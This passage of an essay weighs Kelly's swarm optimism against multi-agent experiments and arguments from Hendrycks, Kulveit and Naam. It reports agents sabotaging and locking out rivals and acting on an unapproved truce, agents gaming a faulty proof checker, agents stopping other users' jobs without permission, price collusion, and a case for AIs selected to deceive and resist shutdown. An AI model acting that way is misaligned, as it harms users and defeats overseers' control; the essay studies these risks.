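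The clinic also provides the paper's best evidence for Kelly. The researchers gave every agent the same few instructions, including to book a same-day visit before ending the call. With nobody in charge, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. In Reynolds's flock, too, good local rules make a leader unnecessary. But people wrote the agents' instructions after studying what had gone wrong, and the coordinator apparently didn't get them.

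Having a leader also helped only in some cases. A leader that ranked the jobs by value helped with the computing budget, but letting only a leader check out did not improve the shared orders.

### Sabotage and cheating

Those users wanted different things but could still compromise. Another of Anthropic's experiments gave three copies of a model orders that left no room for compromise. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs and retaliated by shutting down rival programs, disguising their own and locking other agents out of the machine.

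Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task. The contest was a sensible way to stop fighting, but none of the agents' users had agreed to it.

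Nobody planned the fighting, so it was emergent in Kelly's sense. It also came from an artificial situation. A manager who gave three employees such orders would expect them to ask about them, and it is worrying that the older models rarely did anything like that.

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which the agents shared a goal. Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, and every proof that passed an automatic check went into a library that all of them could study. The agents honestly solved 37 in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the checker, its trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes no conjectures were left.

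DeepMind had forbidden cheating, but only the faulty checker enforced the rule, and fourteen per cent of the agents cheated. About a quarter audited the suspicious proofs, refused to take part or filed complaints, which is rather like the immune system Kelly hopes for. Their response was too slow to save the remaining problems. The bad idea had spread quickly through the same library that spread good ones.

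### Is lost control a price or a danger?

In 1994 Kelly held that making a system adaptable means giving up control of it, and he still does. In *Swarm Intelligence* he says that no institution will control the swarm or be responsible for what it does, which he calls both a blessing and a curse. He would manage it like a garden, using fences, permissions and isolation, and cultivating the kinds of AI that behave well. This assumes that people will notice in time when part of the swarm goes wrong and will still be able to isolate it.

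Neely objects that if the important behaviour comes from how models, tools and permissions fit together, a named person must remain accountable for the whole arrangement. The sepsis experiment supports this on a small scale, since the teams became much safer once one agent was responsible for everything.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks adaptation itself is dangerous. His 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* starts from the same three conditions for natural selection as Kelly. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to gain an advantage by giving their AIs more freedom and fewer ethical constraints, and others to copy what works. After many rounds of this, he argues, the most common AIs will be good at spreading, whether by deceiving people, gaining influence or becoming hard to switch off. He calls such AIs selfish in the biologist's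 sense, in which a gene can be selfish without wanting anything.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of agents cut corners and that their numbers grow 5 per cent faster each month than those of careful agents. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.05 every month, so corner-cutters become the majority after ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 months, or about eight years. If inspectors remove one corner-cutter in twenty each month, the ratio is instead multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 and slowly falls.

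Hendrycks must therefore assume that competition will outweigh people's efforts to select safe AIs. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development has so far been more like dog breeding, which produced obedient animals because people chose which ones had puppies. They accept that AIs are likely to become selfish if they start to evolve without people selecting them.

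*Worse Together* contains a small piece of evidence for Hendrycks. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5's agents rarely did so, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that chose its agents by score alone would tend to favour the ones that interfere, though it might not if it also counted complaints.

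### Drifting away without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed people to create and spread it. If AIs gradually take over these roles, each replacement may make sense to whoever pays for it, but together the replacements would weaken the incentives to look after people, even if the AIs aren't selfish.

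The losses also reinforce one another, even if no machine seizes power and nobody intends the outcome. People who earn less have less influence over politics, and a government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers who want protection.

Kelly's September forecast is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Kelly thinks the main thing to avoid is a central planner, but they point out that a system without one can also move in a direction hardly anybody would choose, and that people would then have nobody to appeal to.

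They assume that people's influence depends largely on being useful. Pensioners are a hard case for this view, since most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them. They vote, own property and have younger relatives. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights and property when almost no one is needed, so we can't settle the question from history.

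### Are many AIs safer than one?

Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, is more afraid of concentrated power. He contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy developers build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to capable AIs. He accepts that the plural future would have accidents and malicious users. But some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power, and he thinks open societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to abandon that model for AI should provide very strong evidence.

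The case for a singleton requires a lot of faith that its builders will be trustworthy and get the design right, and that both they and the AI will stay trustworthy when nobody can overrule them. Naam's alternative also depends on an assumption, that the other AIs can contain the one that goes wrong.

Suppose 100 groups each have a powerful AI, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent a year. If the others stop nine disasters out of ten, this falls to about 1 per cent. Whether many AIs are safer than one depends at least as much on the share of disasters the others can stop as on the number of AIs. Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's post, made this point by imagining a world with a great diversity of nuclear and biological weapons. Defending against such weapons is much harder than attacking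 with them. Defending against attacks on software flaws may be easier, since a defender can use AI to find and repair the flaws first.

Naam says the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. The fights and cheating described above actually happened, though in small, artificial settings. They don't show that a singleton would be any safer, and one with a bad goal would have no rival to report it.

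The checks and balances Naam counts on also require AIs that oppose one another. Anthropic tested this with three to eight agents that sold the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. They all paid the same wholesale price, and in theory such sellers should undercut one another until they earn almost nothing. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.
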